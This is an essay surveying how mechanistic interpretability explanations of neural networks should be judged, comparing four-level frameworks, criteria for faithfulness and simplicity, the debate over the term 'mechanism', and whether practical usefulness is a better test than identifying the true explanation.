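In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) put more weight on defining the task. They want an explanation to cover four levels: the problem a system solves, its algorithm, the basic operations in that algorithm, and the components that carry them out. For example, the problem might be to complete "The capital of France is". The algorithm might raise the scores of words associated with France, such as "Paris" and "euro", and of words associated with capitals, such as "Paris" and "Rome", so that "Paris" has the highest total.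 The basic operation would be looking up associated words, which MLP layers might do.

Vilas and colleagues recommend working on several levels at once, because findings at one level can correct proposals at another. They suggest that if researchers had spelled out the steps of factual recall, they might have described the role of MLP layers more accurately and better predicted the effects of editing those layers. This is speculative, but spelling out the steps would at least have given researchers more predictions to test.

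They also ask for severe tests, meaning tests that an explanation would probably fail if it were wrong. The interventions that seemed to support the coset account of card shuffling were not severe, because networks that could not use cosets responded in much the same way. Known-answer controls are one way to find out how severe a test is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set criteria for a finished explanation. It should describe the network itself rather than a larger product built around it, refer to real entities in the network, give an unbroken causal chain, and make predictions that could prove false. It should also have "explanatory faithfulness", meaning that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer. This is stricter than the circuit scores described earlier, which measure only whether the outputs match. An explanation that describes a pizza network as a clock could predict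 every sum correctly and still not be faithful in this sense.

The test is harder to apply than to define, because researchers have to decide how to translate activity into the steps of an explanation, and a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behaviour on a given set of inputs has a single ideal explanation, while Joshi and colleagues expect evidence to identify only a class of explanations. Both could be right, because an ideal explanation might exist even if no experiment could single it out.

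In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose ways to choose between rivals. They favour explanations that are simple, predict new data and are "hard to vary", which means that no small change improves the balance between accuracy and complexity:

log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation that needs a special exception for every surprising result would rank poorly, because each exception adds complexity. But different measures of complexity can rank explanations differently.

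Ross and Bassett would restrict the word "mechanism" to detailed physical causes at a small scale, such as ion channels opening, because this narrow use conveys the most information. They distinguish it from a broad use that covers almost any causal system. Some neuroscientists also use the word for correlates and mathematical properties that are not causes. Ross and Bassett don't think every good explanation has to be a mechanism in the narrow sense, and they would describe other causal systems as pathways, cascades, circuits or networks.

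Their proposal would make claims in neuroscience clearer, but it suits AI less well. The lowest level of an artificial network is arithmetic on its weights, which researchers already know in full. They want an explanation at a higher level, as Vilas and colleagues recognise, and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do too. Under the narrow definition, most of what interpretability researchers call mechanisms would need another name, though they could be just as causal and well supported.

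### Is usefulness a better test?

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by its practical results, an argument that Joshi and colleagues describe and answer. Researchers would choose test tasks where success should bring them closer to an ultimate goal, such as making AI safer, and measure progress by performance on those tasks. They would not have to rely on scores that are weak evidence of a network's internal structure, such as how well a sparse autoencoder reproduces its activity, or settle which of several explanations is correct when they only need a method that works.

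Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. A probe might detect dishonest answers in a test only because they happen to be longer than honest ones, and it would then miss short lies. To justify relying on the probe elsewhere, researchers have to rule out explanations of its success that hold only in the test, which brings back the question of identification. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that failed on new kinds of data and edits that stopped working when researchers rephrased the prompt.

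The reply is strongest when researchers cannot test the real goal directly, for instance when they want to predict how a model will behave in situations that haven't arisen yet. It is weaker when they can keep testing a tool in the conditions where they use it. A monitor that keeps catching errors in varied new data deserves some trust even if nobody knows how it works. A causal explanation can also fail in new conditions if its assumptions no longer hold, but researchers who have stated those assumptions will know what to check.

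The two standards overlap in *Evaluating Explanations*, which counts practical usefulness as one of several signs of a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose, and that steering a model requires less than guaranteeing its safety. Lin and Liu would exempt engineering work from their requirements if its authors avoid causal language, for instance by reporting only how often an edit produced the desired answer.
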